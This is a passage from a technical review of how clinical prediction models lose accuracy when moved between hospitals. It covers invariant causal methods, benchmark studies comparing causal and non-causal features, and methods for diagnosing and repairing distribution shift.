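| Test order | 47% with it, 2% without | 13% with it, 5% without | No |
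| Sign and test order | 76% with both | 34% with both | No |

One of the two stable sets is empty, so they have no input in common and invariant causal prediction returns an empty set. This is correct, since neither the sign nor the order causes sepsis, but it doesn't help predict sepsis. The method of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues instead keeps the stable set that predicts best, which here contains only the sign.

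Invariant causal prediction can also select no inputs even when one of them is a cause. Suppose age affects the risk of sepsis, but both hospitals have patients of the same ages. The average risk is the same at both, so the empty set is stable and the method drops age. If the hospitals differ in so many ways that no set is stable, the method again selects no inputs. Both methods are also slow, because 40 inputs have more than a trillion subsets, and neither suits images, where a single pixel means little.

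### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimisation (IRM) in 2019 to avoid this search. A neural network constructs its own inputs. One part of it, φ, turns each patient's record into a list of numbers, and a final step, f, turns the list into a risk. If Rₑ is the average error at source hospital e, training should

minimise Σₑ Rₑ(f ∘ φ), on condition that f is the best possible final step at every source hospital.

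Suppose φ passes on both the sign and the test order. For patients with both, the best final step f predicts 76% at hospital A and 34% at hospital B. No single f is best at both hospitals, so the condition rules out this φ. If φ passes on only the sign, the same f is best at both. In practice, developers replace the strict condition with a penalty that grows the further f is from the best final step at each hospital.

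A related method, risk extrapolation (REx), compares the sizes of the errors:

minimise Σₑ Rₑ + β × (variance of Rₑ between hospitals)

A larger β penalizes unequal performance across hospitals more heavily. This can be a mistake if one hospital's patients are harder to tell apart, because even the best possible model would have a larger error there. A model could then lower its penalty by getting worse at the easier hospital.

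Rosenfeld and colleagues identified major cases in which IRM fails, and other researchers have since proposed several extensions. One kind of failure is easy to construct. Suppose doctors at hospital A order, on average, one more lactate test and two more blood cultures for a patient with sepsis than for other patients. At hospital B, they order two more lactate tests and one more culture. Neither number is stable, but the total is three extra tests at both hospitals. If the total otherwise varies equally at both, IRM will treat it as a stable predictor. At hospital C, where doctors order one extra test of each kind, the total is only two, so the model underestimates the risk for patients with sepsis.

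Training data from hospital C would have exposed the coincidence. But when the records contain more local habits, a network can find more combinations of them that happen to cancel out, so the developer needs more source hospitals to rule those combinations out.

### Early benchmarks

Machine-learning researchers call each source of data a domain, and they test these methods by training on some domains and predicting in others. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a testbed with seven image datasets and nine algorithms. Carefully implemented standard training did as well as the best specialised methods on all seven datasets.

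Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also pointed out a problem with how earlier comparisons chose methods' settings. Most methods have settings, such as the strength of a penalty, that a developer must choose without seeing outcomes from the target domain. Researchers who choose them by checking results in the target domain will report better performance than a hospital could expect. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore consider a method incomplete unless it comes with a rule for choosing its settings. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) attributes most of the gains reported before DomainBed to inconsistent evaluation. It also reports that on WILDS, a later benchmark of ten real datasets that include tissue images, large losses remained even for methods that excelled on artificial tasks.

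The benchmarks may have contained too few shortcuts to test the causal methods well. *Spawrious* (2023) objects that only one of DomainBed's datasets, ColoredMNIST, contains explicit shortcuts. It consists of handwritten digits coloured so that the colour helps to predict the label. The colour matches the label in 90% of images in one domain, 80% in another and 10% in the third. A model that used only the colour would be right for 60% of images on average and 80% in the median domain, and neither figure would show that its accuracy in the third domain was only 10%.

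*Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) found this pattern in real models, which were accurate in the first two domains and poor in the third. Adding another domain where the colour usually matched the label did not solve the problem, but adding a domain where the colour usually did not match brought the worst result much closer to the typical one. For developers of clinical models, data from one source hospital where a shortcut fails may be more useful than data from several where it works.

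### Sixteen tasks from health to voting

*Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, by Vivian Nastl and Moritz Hardt, examined the choice of inputs more than the choice of algorithm. If causal relationships are more stable than others, a model that uses only causal features should lose less accuracy in a new domain. Nastl and Hardt tested this on 16 tabular tasks, such as predicting whether someone has diabetes, is unemployed or voted in an election. Fourteen of the tasks came from the TableShift benchmark, where Gardner and colleagues had already found that specialised methods did not systematically beat standard training.

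They sorted the features by consulting published research, government sources and a medical practitioner. For diabetes, they had 25 features:

| Group | Rule | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Almost certainly affects the outcome, and the reverse is hard to argue | 4 | Sex, education, past smoking, marital status |
| Arguably causal | All causal features, plus those that plausibly affect the outcome, even if it may also affect them | 17 | Body mass index, diet, exercise |
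| Anti-causal | The outcome almost certainly affects it, and the reverse is hard to argue | 6 | High blood pressure, stroke, health insurance |
| Other | No clear direct link | 2 | State, year of the survey |

For each group of features, they trained ensembles of decision trees, several kinds of neural network, methods designed for robustness, and five causal methods, including IRM and REx. They tried up to 50 settings per method and chose among them using only data from the training domains. In total, they trained 42,000 models for the main results.

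In all 16 tasks, the models with all the features were the most accurate, both in the training domains and in the new one. This holds "up to error bars", so in some tasks they may only have matched another model. The models with arguably causal features also did at least as well in every task as those with the smaller set of causal features. In seven tasks, the models with only causal features did little more than predict the most common outcome for everyone.

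In seven tasks, models using all the features also lost significantly less accuracy in the new domain than models using only the causal ones. The causal features had the smaller loss in only one task, predicting death in hospital, because the model predicted survival for essentially everyone, so changes in the features could hardly affect its predictions. The losses with all features and with the arguably causal ones were indistinguishable in 15 tasks.

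In all five tasks that had anti-causal features, adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in the new domain. This happened even though the anti-causal features on their own predicted no better than a constant in the training domains, and did extremely badly in the new domain in two of the tasks.

The specialised causal methods need at least two training domains, which eight tasks provided. These methods did not beat standard models that used the arguably causal features in any of the eight. Invariant causal prediction identified any causes in only one of the six tasks where the researchers applied it. Another algorithm for finding causes classified weeks worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, when it is more likely an effect.

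Nastl and Hardt may have sorted some features wrongly, so they repeated the comparison after removing each causal feature in turn, and after adding single features to the arguably causal group. They also tested 500 random sets of features for each task. The only sets that did clearly better than using all the features came from ASSISTments, where the task is to predict whether a student will answer a question correctly. All of these sets left out the skill that the question tested, such as rounding. That skill almost certainly affects whether the student answers correctly, so this exception doesn't favour causal features either.

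### How the health tasks defined a new domain

These results count against causal features only for the kinds of change that the tasks contained. In the eight health tasks, the domains were groups of people:

| Task | Training domains | New domain |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | White people | Other racial groups |
| High blood pressure | Underweight or normal weight | Overweight or obese |
| Death in hospital | Private insurance, Medicaid and others | Medicare |
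| Length of intensive care | Private insurance, Medicaid and others | Medicare |
| Readmission | Referrals, transfers and others | Emergency room |
| Lead in children's blood | Higher family income | Lower family income |
| Sepsis | Up to 47 hours in intensive care | More than 47 hours |
| Use of health care | Public insurance | Private insurance only |

None of the tasks holds out a hospital for testing. The two tasks on death and length of stay use data from MIMIC, which come from a single hospital. The sepsis task includes the hospital as an input, so a model could learn a separate risk for each one.

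This matters most for inputs that reflect clinicians' decisions. The task of predicting death in hospital has 7,491 features: age, gender, ethnicity and, for each of 104 measurements, three numbers per hour over 24 hours. One number is the measured value, and the other two record whether staff took the measurement and how long ago they last did so. Patients with Medicare and patients with private insurance were in the same hospital, where the same staff ordered the tests. A test order therefore probably meant much the same in both domains, and a model could safely use it. The task can't show whether an order would mean the same at a hospital where staff order tests differently.

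The causal group in this task also represents the causes of death poorly. It contains 5 of the 7,491 features: age, gender, ethnicity, height and weight. None of these records whether the patient is in shock or can breathe unaided. The theorem in favour of causal predictors assumes that the inputs include every direct cause, so it doesn't apply to a model with only these five.

In some tasks, the larger group of arguably causal features is almost the same as the full set, which weakens what should be a fairer test. For sepsis it contains 39 of the 40 features, leaving out only the hospital, and for readmission it contains 42 of 46. When the two sets perform equally well in these tasks, we learn little about whether causes are more stable than other inputs.

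The ASSISTments task is the closest to moving a model between hospitals. Its models were trained on data from about 700 schools and tested on 10 others, and it was the only task in which leaving out a feature clearly helped. This is only one task, but it is a reason to be cautious about applying the other 15 results to models moved to a new institution.

Each task also has only one new domain, while the theorem concerns the worst case over many. The researchers reached the same conclusions whether they used accuracy or balanced accuracy, which weights the rare and common outcomes equally. But neither measure tests calibration, which the change in ordering habits harmed most in the sepsis example.

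The study is therefore strong evidence against training only on features known to be causes, a rule that many readers might take from the theory. It is much weaker evidence about whether a developer should drop a particular unstable input, such as test orders, before sending a model to another hospital.

Nastl and Hardt conclude that data of this kind rarely meet the theory's assumptions, but they do not claim to have refuted the theory. They argue that proponents of causal methods now have to provide real benchmark datasets on which these methods succeed. They also offer a simple explanation for their results. Under covariate shift, the best predictor in one domain is also the best in the other, provided that both contain the same kinds of people, so the developer should use every feature that improves prediction.

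They suggest two clinical problems where causal methods might do better. One is the pneumonia model that treated asthma as protective. The other comes from Nestor and colleagues, who trained models on MIMIC records from 2001 and 2002 and tested them on later years. Models that used the raw records became much less accurate when the hospital changed its clinical information system in 2008. Models stayed surprisingly accurate if the researchers first grouped different recordings of the same bodily quantity into one clinical concept.

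This is a real change in how a hospital recorded its data, and expert knowledge prevented most of the damage. But the experts needed to know which database entries measured the same thing, not which measurements cause death. The change resembles the switch of diagnosis codes that harmed the replicas of Epic's sepsis model, and the result is better evidence for careful data preparation than for causal features.

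### Were the causal features stable?

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, re-examined the three of the 16 tasks in which causal features had fallen furthest behind. They used Nastl and Hardt's own measurements of how much each feature's relationship to the outcome changed between domains. This relationship had changed most for several causal features, including race and place of birth in the income task, and had hardly changed for many of the non-causal features.

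In these tasks, using all the features meant adding stable inputs to unstable ones, which unsurprisingly helped. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that Nastl and Hardt either misclassified some features or lacked data on hidden common causes. They argue that the results show the theory's assumptions did not hold, and Nastl and Hardt had said something similar.

The measurements are weaker evidence of misclassification than they may seem, because each covers only one feature. A real cause can have an unstable relationship to the outcome when another cause is left out, as in the earlier example of age and frailty.

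*Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines* (2023), in a version revised after Nastl and Hardt's study, gives some support to how they sorted features. It describes a method that builds a model from simple rules and prefers rules that are stable between domains. On six of the tasks, the researchers compared this method with its ordinary counterpart by counting how many of the first ten features each chose were on Nastl and Hardt's causal list. The method that prefers stable rules chose more causal features in four tasks and the same number in one. Causal status and stability therefore seem to be related in these data, though the comparison doesn't show that the predictions improved.

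Machlanski and colleagues also simulated a case in which causal features win:

outcome = a × (causal feature) + s × b × (non-causal features) + noise

(As written, the equation makes the other features causes too, with an effect that changes, but the arithmetic is the same if they are only correlated with the outcome.) In training, s = 1. With a single non-causal feature, b = 1 and all variances equal to 1, one can calculate the mean squared error of each model in a new domain:

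| s in the new domain | All features | Causal feature only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| −1 (reversed) | 5.0 | 2.0 |

The non-causal feature does no harm until it loses half its effect. Machlanski and colleagues tested only an unchanged effect (s = 1) and a complete reversal (s = −1), which is an extreme case.

They also mention that a cause can be a poor predictor when staff record it inaccurately but record an effect precisely. For instance, a patient's estimate of how much she smoked twenty years ago may predict lung cancer less well than a scan does. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that causal theory can't be reduced to a rule for selecting features, so on the practical point they hardly disagree with Nastl and Hardt.

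### Hidden common causes

Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, try to explain both why standard training does so well and why extra features help. They blame hidden confounding, in which an unrecorded variable affects both the inputs and the outcome, and its distribution differs between domains:

hospital → hidden variable → inputs, outcome

In this situation there may be no stable relationship among the recorded variables for methods such as IRM to find. Extra features can still help, even if they don't affect the outcome, because they carry information about the hidden variable.

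The frailty example shows how an input that doesn't affect survival can still help a model transfer. A model that uses only age predicts an 8% risk of death for 80-year-olds, but 11% of those at the target hospital die because more of them are frail. Suppose that 80% of frail patients and 10% of the others use a walking aid, and that the aid itself has no effect on survival. A model that also uses this input predicts a 12.7% risk for 80-year-olds with an aid and 5.9% for those without. More of them use an aid at the target hospital, so the model's average prediction there rises to 9.4%, which removes about half of the error.

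The improvement depends on staff at both hospitals recording walking aids the same way. If nurses at the target hospital recorded only half of the walking aids, the average prediction would fall to 7.7%, slightly worse than the average using age alone. So even with Reddy and colleagues' explanation, we still need to know how an input arises.

They also argue that a model should learn relationships specific to each domain. In one simulation, the outcome rises with the input in every domain, but domains with high inputs have low outcomes overall. In a regression on the pooled data, the outcome therefore appears to fall as the input rises, and IRM, REx and a method that minimises the worst domain's error produce similar mistakes. The researchers corrected the direction by adding summary figures for each domain, such as the mean and spread of the input, to the regression. A new hospital could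 supply these figures without knowing any outcomes.

Abbavaram, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, in *When Shifts Happen*, a later presentation by the same team, compared methods using Nastl and Hardt's groups of features. These are the accuracies in new domains:

| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted decision trees | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Standard neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
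| Minimising the worst group's error | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| REx | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

The narrow causal group did worst with every method, as Nastl and Hardt had found. But the arguably causal features slightly beat the full set with three of the five methods. These differences are about one percentage point or less and have no error bars, so they may be noise. Still, they suggest that using every feature helps little once the model has most of the plausible causes.

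The results for IRM and REx are hard to interpret. With all the features, IRM reached only 71.2% in the training domains, compared with 83.6% for the standard network, so its penalty may have been too strong. Nastl and Hardt, who tuned each method extensively, found that the causal methods usually performed between standard models using the causal features and standard models using the arguably causal ones.

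### A gain at a held-out hospital system

Zhang and Li (2026) report a better result in *Learning Clinical Representations Under Systematic Distribution Shift*. They used records from four hospital systems to predict death in hospital, readmission within 30 days and deterioration within 48 hours. They trained on three systems and tested on the fourth, a kind of test that Nastl and Hardt's health tasks lacked.

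Their method assumes that a patient's record reflects both her physical state and the hospital's practices, but that only her physical state affects the outcome. The network should therefore keep the information about her state and discard the traces of the hospital. Training minimises

prediction error + γ × (differences between the hospitals' best final steps) − λ × (error in identifying the hospital)

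The γ term is a version of IRM's penalty. The λ term uses a second network, which is trained to identify the hospital from the list of numbers that the main network produces, while the main network is trained to make that identification fail.

Zhang and Li compared this with standard training and with two kinds of pretraining, in which a network first learns from records without outcomes. In masked pretraining, it fills in hidden parts of a record, and in contrastive pretraining, it learns which records belong together. All the networks had the same design and about 40 million parameters. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted risks and observed frequencies.

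| Method | AUROC, source systems | AUROC, new system | Calibration error, new system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.865 | 0.819 | 0.055 |
| Masked pretraining | 0.861 | 0.812 | 0.061 |
| Contrastive pretraining | 0.858 | 0.806 | 0.066 |
| Zhang and Li's method | 0.867 | 0.842 | 0.039 |

The AUROC at the new system was 0.023 higher than with standard training, and the calibration error was 29% lower. The drop in AUROC from the source systems to the new one shrank from 0.046 to 0.025. Both penalties seem to have contributed, because the AUROC fell to 0.831 without the λ term and 0.834 without the γ term. A simple classifier could identify the hospital from the network's numbers with 39.7% accuracy, compared with 72.1% after standard training. Guessing among three equally large systems would give 33%.

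These gains are worth having if they are real, but Zhang and Li do not name the hospital systems, say how many patients they included or give confidence intervals. With 200 deaths among 2,000 patients, the standard error of an AUROC of 0.82 is about 0.02, nearly as large as the improvement. With ten times as many patients, it would be about 0.006. Testing all the methods on the same patients makes the comparison more precise than this, but we still can't tell from a single held-out system how much the gain varies from one hospital to another.

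The paper also doesn't explain how the researchers chose γ and λ. If they tried several values and kept those that worked best at the fourth system, the comparison has the same flaw that DomainBed found in earlier work. The baselines leave out boosted decision trees, which did best in the comparison by Abbavaram and colleagues. They also don't include a model trained on the fourth system's own patients, which would show what accuracy was possible there.

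The method's assumption is doubtful for at least one outcome, readmission within 30 days, because this depends partly on when the hospital discharges patients and what care it arranges. The λ term can also discard useful information if death rates differ between hospitals. Makar and colleagues avoided this problem by weighting their data before applying a penalty. Zhang and Li say they aim to hide which hospital treated a patient among patients with the same outcome, but their formula penalises any information about the hospital.

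This result is still closer to what Nastl and Hardt asked for than any result on their own 16 tasks, because the model was tested at an institution that supplied no training data. It doesn't yet meet their request for a benchmark, because the paper doesn't identify the hospital systems, so other researchers can't repeat the comparison.

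## Tracing a loss of accuracy to its cause

External validation measures how much accuracy a model loses, but the target hospital usually differs in many ways at once. To choose a repair, its staff need to know which differences caused the loss. A causal graph can help them find out, even if nobody used one to build the model.

### Dividing a loss among mechanisms

A causal graph splits the joint distribution into mechanisms, each of which is the distribution of one variable given its direct causes. In *Why did the Model Fail?*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023) construct hypothetical hospitals by combining some mechanisms from the source hospital with others from the target. They then compare the model's loss, or average error, across these hospitals.

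Suppose two mechanisms differ, the mix of patients' ages and doctors' habits in ordering a test:

| Age mix | Test ordering | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Source | 0.10 |
| Target | Source | 0.13 |
| Source | Target | 0.12 |
| Target | Target | 0.18 |

The two changes together raise the loss by 0.08, but separately they raise it by 0.03 and 0.02. The remaining 0.03 appears only when both occur, perhaps because ordering habits differ most for older patients.

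The amount attributed to each change therefore depends on which comes first. If age changes first, it adds 0.03 and ordering then adds 0.05. If ordering changes first, it adds 0.02 and age then adds 0.06. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players, averages each change's contribution over all possible sequences, which gives (0.03 + 0.06) ÷ 2 = 0.045 for age and (0.05 + 0.02) ÷ 2 = 0.035 for ordering.

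These shares always add up to the total. A mechanism's share is zero if the mechanism has not changed or if its change makes no difference to the loss, and negative if its change tends to help the model. But the shares don't show how much a repair would reduce the loss. If a developer could completely undo the effect of the age change, the loss would fall by 0.06, from 0.18 to 0.12, even though the age change's share is 0.045.

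No real hospital combines the target's ages with the source's ordering habits, so Zhang and colleagues estimate the loss for that combination by weighting source patients. If 20% of the source's patients and 40% of the target's are over 75, each older source patient counts twice and each younger one 0.75 times. To change the ordering habits too, they multiply by a second weight. This is the probability of the patient's test order, given its causes, at the target divided by the same probability at the source. They obtain the weights from classifiers trained to distinguish the two hospitals' patients. Ten mechanisms would require 1,024 combinations, so they use approximations for large graphs.

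The graph determines which mechanisms a developer can blame for a rise in loss. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which a model's loss rises by the same amount in two situations. In the first, the outcome becomes more common, which makes its symptoms more common too. The developer should blame the change in the outcome's frequency. In the second, a cause of the outcome becomes more common, which makes the outcome more common, so the developer should blame the change in the cause's frequency. A developer with the wrong graph would divide the loss differently, but the shares would still add up to the total, so checking the sum wouldn't reveal the mistake.

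### From the Midwest to the South

Zhang and colleagues tried the method on eICU, a database of American intensive care records. They trained a model to predict death at four Midwestern hospitals and tested it on 250 patients from four Southern ones. Earlier work had found that accuracy fell only slightly when models were moved between hospitals like this, so the researchers made the drop larger by removing many of the older patients from the Midwestern data.

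The Brier score rose by 0.0366 in the South. The method attributed 0.0108 of this, or 29.5%, to the difference in age. The researchers then added older Midwestern patients to the training data and trained a new model. The new model performed 10.8% better in the South, and the performance gap between the two regions shrank by 36.6%. Adding these patients worked better than retraining on the pooled data or on the 250 Southern patients alone.

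The test shows that the method can find a change the researchers planted. It is weaker evidence that the method can explain a natural loss, because nobody knows what caused the other 70%. The method attributed much of that share to mechanisms such as how vital signs depend on age and other demographics, which the researchers left for later work. The repair was also unusually easy for them because they had set aside the patients the model needed.

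Zhang and colleagues also assumed their causal graph. They based it on one that Singh and colleagues had found in the same database and had meant only as a summary of dependencies.

### Splitting a loss without a graph

A developer who doesn't trust any graph can still ask the coarser question of whether the model failed because the target hospital has different patients or because similar patients have different outcomes there. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) answer this question by comparing outcomes only among the kinds of patients that both hospitals have.

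They define a shared population in which each kind of patient x gets a weight proportional to

p(x) × q(x) ÷ (p(x) + q(x))

where p(x) and q(x) are the frequencies of x at the source and the target. A kind of patient that is missing from either hospital gets no weight. For example, suppose 80% of the source's patients and 20% of the target's are under 75. The shared population then contains equal numbers of younger and older patients. Suppose also that the model is wrong for 10% of younger and 20% of older patients at the source, and for 12% and 26% at the target.

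| Mix of patients | Outcomes as at | Error | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Source | 12.0% | |
| Shared | Source | 15.0% | +3.0 (patients) |
| Shared | Target | 19.0% | +4.0 (outcomes) |
| Target | Target | 23.2% | +4.2 (patients) |

The different mix of patients accounts for 7.2 points of the loss, and the change in P(Y|X) for 4.0.

Cai and colleagues tested this on census data, using a model that predicts whether someone has a job. Its accuracy was 70% in West Virginia, where they trained it, and 61% in Maryland. The method attributed 6.3 points of the loss to a change in P(Y|X), with a standard error of about 1 point, and 2.1 points to the different mix of people. This was correct, because the researchers had deliberately left out education, which affects employment and tends to be higher in Maryland. When they added education to the West Virginia data and retrained the model, its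 accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

In another test, a model trained only on people aged 25 or under lost 17 points of accuracy when used on the general population. The method attributed almost all of this loss to the change in the mix of people. Weighting the training data could not repair the loss, because the data included nobody over 25, but new data from people of all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. When younger people were merely over-represented, weighting the existing data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%.

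The same split can explain why a repair fails. Cai and colleagues studied a network they had trained to classify land use from satellite images, with a penalty for internal features that differed between old and new images. This penalty resembles the one described earlier for hiding which hospital treated a patient.

| Accuracy lost to | Standard training | Features forced to look alike |
|---|---|---|
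| Different features | 7.4 points | 1.7 points |
| Different outcomes for the same features | 0.0 points | 5.3 points |
| Total | 7.4 points | 7.0 points |

The penalty made the features of old and new images more alike, but hardly reduced the loss of accuracy. This happened because the network had mapped old and new images with different kinds of land use to the same numbers. A clinical network trained with such a penalty could similarly map patients with different risks to the same numbers.

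### How often the outcomes change

Liu, Wang and colleagues, in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, applied Cai and colleagues' method to census and traffic data. They looked at 169 cases where moving a model to another place or period lowered its accuracy by more than 8 percentage points. In 87.2% of these cases, a change in P(Y|X) accounted for more than half of the loss. For instance, when they moved an income model from California to Puerto Rico, accuracy fell by 10.3 points, and the change in P(Y|X) accounted for 89% of that loss.

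They suspect that missing variables are the reason, as with education in Maryland. Hospital records also omit important causes, such as frailty, so changes in P(Y|X) may be just as common between hospitals. But none of these datasets contain hospital records, so the proportion could be quite different there. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023; revised 2025) extended the study to eight datasets and 45 methods. Changes in P(Y|X) were still the most common kind, and methods designed for robustness did no better than ordinary ones.

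The kind of change also affects how a developer should choose a model. In two examples where a change in the mix of people caused most of the loss, the models that were most accurate at the source also tended to be most accurate at the target (R² of 0.75 and 0.84). This relationship was weaker in five examples where a change in P(Y|X) caused most of the loss (R² between 0.04 and 0.51). When P(Y|X) changes, an internal test is therefore a poor guide to which model will do best elsewhere.

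In commonly used datasets, Liu and colleagues also tested models trained on one demographic group, such as white men, on another, such as non-white women. These models did almost as well as models trained on the second group. Most of Nastl and Hardt's health tasks also defined a new domain as a different group of people, so P(Y|X) may have changed less in those tasks than it would between hospitals.

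Finding that P(Y|X) has changed does not reveal why. Liu and colleagues narrow the search by fitting one model to each place and looking for the people whose predictions differ most between the two models. For California and Puerto Rico, these were college graduates in jobs such as management, business and education. At a hospital, they might be patients who had a lactate test, and investigators would then at least know whose charts to read.

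Other methods look for changes in the data without measuring their effect on a model. *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (2022) tests separately for changes in P(X), P(Y), P(X|Y) and P(Y|X). *What is Different Between These Datasets?* (2024) aims to explain differences between datasets in terms people can understand.

### Why fairness did not carry over

A model can stay accurate overall while becoming much worse for one group of patients. Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, used a causal graph to investigate two such failures. For each variable, they first weighted the patients so that its direct causes had the same distribution in both places, then tested whether the variable's distribution given those causes was also the same.

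One model for classifying photographs of skin conditions was trained on 12,024 cases from a service covering 17 sites in two US states and tested on 1,843 cases from Colombia. The largest gap in accuracy between age groups was 1.05 percentage points in the US and 12.86 points in Colombia.

All the mechanisms in the graph had changed. The Colombian patients were older, with a median age of 44 compared with 40. Three of the 27 categories of skin condition differed in frequency even among patients of the same age and sex. The images also differed between the two countries for patients with the same condition, age and sex. Older women with one type of skin growth, for example, had a median of five photographs per case in Colombia and three in the US.

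The other model predicted which intensive care patients would stay longer than three days. Schrouff and colleagues trained it on 80% of the 17,641 patients from the general units of one Boston hospital, and tested it on 10,442 patients from the same hospital's cardiac units. The largest gap between age groups was about 7 points in both sets of units, but the model performed worse for patients aged 45 to 64 than for others in the general units, and better for them than for others in the cardiac units.

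In their tests, Schrouff and colleagues found changes in patients' age and sex, in five of 30 other illnesses, and in treatments. They found no significant change in laboratory results and vital signs, or in length of stay, after adjusting for the causes of each. They call this kind of combination a compound shift, and they think the reason for admission, which the model did not have, explains most of the shift.

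They then tried to make the model fair by adjusting its predictions for each age group in the general units. The gap in accuracy there fell from 7 points to 0.8, but in the cardiac units it grew to 11.4. To see how this can happen, suppose a model finds 80% of long stays among younger patients in the general units and 70% among older ones. Lowering the threshold for older patients raises their figure to 80%. But if the model already found 80% in both groups in the cardiac units, the lower threshold might raise the figure for older patients there to 90%, creating a gap.

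According to their theory, this kind of fairness carries over if, among patients with the same outcome and of the same age group, the inputs have the same distribution in both places. This condition failed in both applications. The tests show only which mechanisms changed, not how much each contributed to the gap. A nonsignificant result is weak evidence of stability, because the researchers compared averages, sometimes of a summary of the data, and could have missed a change that affected only some patients. They advise using the tests to find potential problems, not to certify that a variable is stable.

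### Detecting and repairing shifts in Toronto

Hospitals may have to decide whether to keep using a model before they know enough patients' outcomes to work out why its accuracy has fallen. Subasri and colleagues tested a detector at seven Toronto hospitals that doesn't require outcomes, because it compares only the source model's predictions for the two settings. The model, a neural network, used 91 inputs to estimate each patient's risk of death and made a new prediction every 24 hours.

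The detector found a shift when a model moved from community hospitals to academic ones, but not in the other direction. The results can differ because each direction tests a different model, trained on different patients. The researchers suggest that the shift may be due to community hospitals admitting more people from nursing homes, or to differences between city and suburb.

They then used patients' outcomes to check what harm the shifts had done:

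| Shift | Patients | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Community to academic hospital | 65 and over | −0.05 |
| Community to academic hospital | Younger | +0.07 |
| Number of BNP tests (a marker of heart failure) | Nervous system diseases | −0.26 |
| Number of D-dimer tests (a marker of blood clots) | Digestive diseases | −0.16 |

The losses after the changes in testing are much larger than the average loss of 0.037 among published intensive care models. But they come from small groups of patients, out of many the researchers examined, so some of the most extreme figures are probably partly due to chance. The younger patients' result is also less favourable than it looks, because the area under their precision-recall curve fell by 0.26.

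To recover the lost accuracy, the researchers compared several ways of training the model. Training on all seven hospitals raised the AUROC by an average of 0.04 at both academic and community hospitals. Training first on community hospitals raised it by 0.05 at community hospitals, but the difference between the two gains is too small to matter given the variation between sites. But adding community patients during further training made the model steadily worse at academic hospitals, and one hospital did best when the researchers left out another hospital's data.

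They also simulated using the model from March 2019 to August 2020 and updating it whenever the detector raised an alarm. This worked better than updating at fixed intervals. For the COVID-19 period, the paper reports an AUROC 0.44 higher than without updates, which is hard to believe. AUROC can't exceed 1, so the model without updates would have scored at most 0.56, yet elsewhere the paper reports that it scored 0.75 to 0.87 for several large groups of patients. The updates may well have helped, but we can't judge how much from this figure.

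The study shows that hospitals can find some harmful changes without waiting for outcomes, but it does not measure how much each cause contributes to a loss of accuracy. The researchers could link the alarms to laboratory tests because they already knew when the number of tests had changed and had chosen the periods accordingly.

### What a diagnosis requires

Dividing a loss among mechanisms requires a credible graph, and Zhang and colleagues also assume that the records include every variable in it. Suppose two hospitals differ only in that the target hospital's patients are frailer, and neither hospital records frailty. At any given age, more of the target's patients then use a walking aid, have abnormal laboratory results and die. The method would attribute the loss to as many as three mechanisms, although only frailty had changed. The two-way split would at least show correctly that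 P(Y|X) had changed, but not why.

Both methods also require the hospitals to have similar kinds of patients. This is a serious problem with images because networks can often identify the hospital almost perfectly. If a classifier is nearly certain where every image came from, the two hospitals have hardly any comparable images, and those few get very large weights. Zhang and colleagues applied their method to tissue images from five hospitals and attributed most of the losses to changes in P(X), not P(Y|X). This fits other evidence that methods for aligning images help on this dataset. But they treated the whole image as one variable, so the result doesn't show whether the stain or the tissue differed, and it may depend on a small number of comparable images.

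A developer also needs outcomes from the target hospital to measure the total loss or a change in P(Y|X). The effect of the age mix alone can be estimated from the ages of the target's patients and the outcomes of the source's. In the move to the South, perhaps 10 to 25 of the 250 patients there died. If the squared errors had a standard deviation of 0.15, which is plausible for such an outcome, the standard error of the South's Brier score would be about 0.01. The total loss was only 0.0366, so a share of 29.5% is much less precise than it looks.

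Neither method can split a drop in AUROC, the measure most studies report. Both need a loss that can be calculated separately for each patient, and AUROC compares patients in pairs. Investigators therefore have to choose a measure such as the Brier score beforehand and collect the individual predictions.

A hospital with thousands of recorded outcomes could meet most of these requirements, but it could also retrain the model on its own patients. With only 250 outcomes, the targeted repair did better than retraining. A diagnosis may therefore be most useful to hospitals with few outcomes, although it is also least precise there.

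## Local testing, updating and training on more hospitals

The main alternatives to building causal knowledge into a model are to test the model on a hospital's own patients, adjust it when its predictions are wrong, or use a model trained at many hospitals. A hospital that can do any of these may not need a causal graph, but they all require data. Knowing how the data arise can help when a hospital has too little.

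### Valid for a stated setting

Researchers often call a model "validated" once it has passed a test at another hospital. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* warns that readers may wrongly take the word as a sign of approval for clinical use. Sperrin, Riley and colleagues (2022), in *Targeted validation*, consider the word meaningless unless researchers specify the population and setting.

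Their example is T-MACS, a model that estimates the probability of a heart attack in emergency patients with chest pain. Its developers built it with data from one Manchester hospital and tested it at others in the city. Those tests support using the model in Manchester but not in London, and a later test in Australia and New Zealand adds little evidence for either city. By the same reasoning, a hospital that builds a model only for its own patients may not need external validation if its dataset is large and its internal test is careful.

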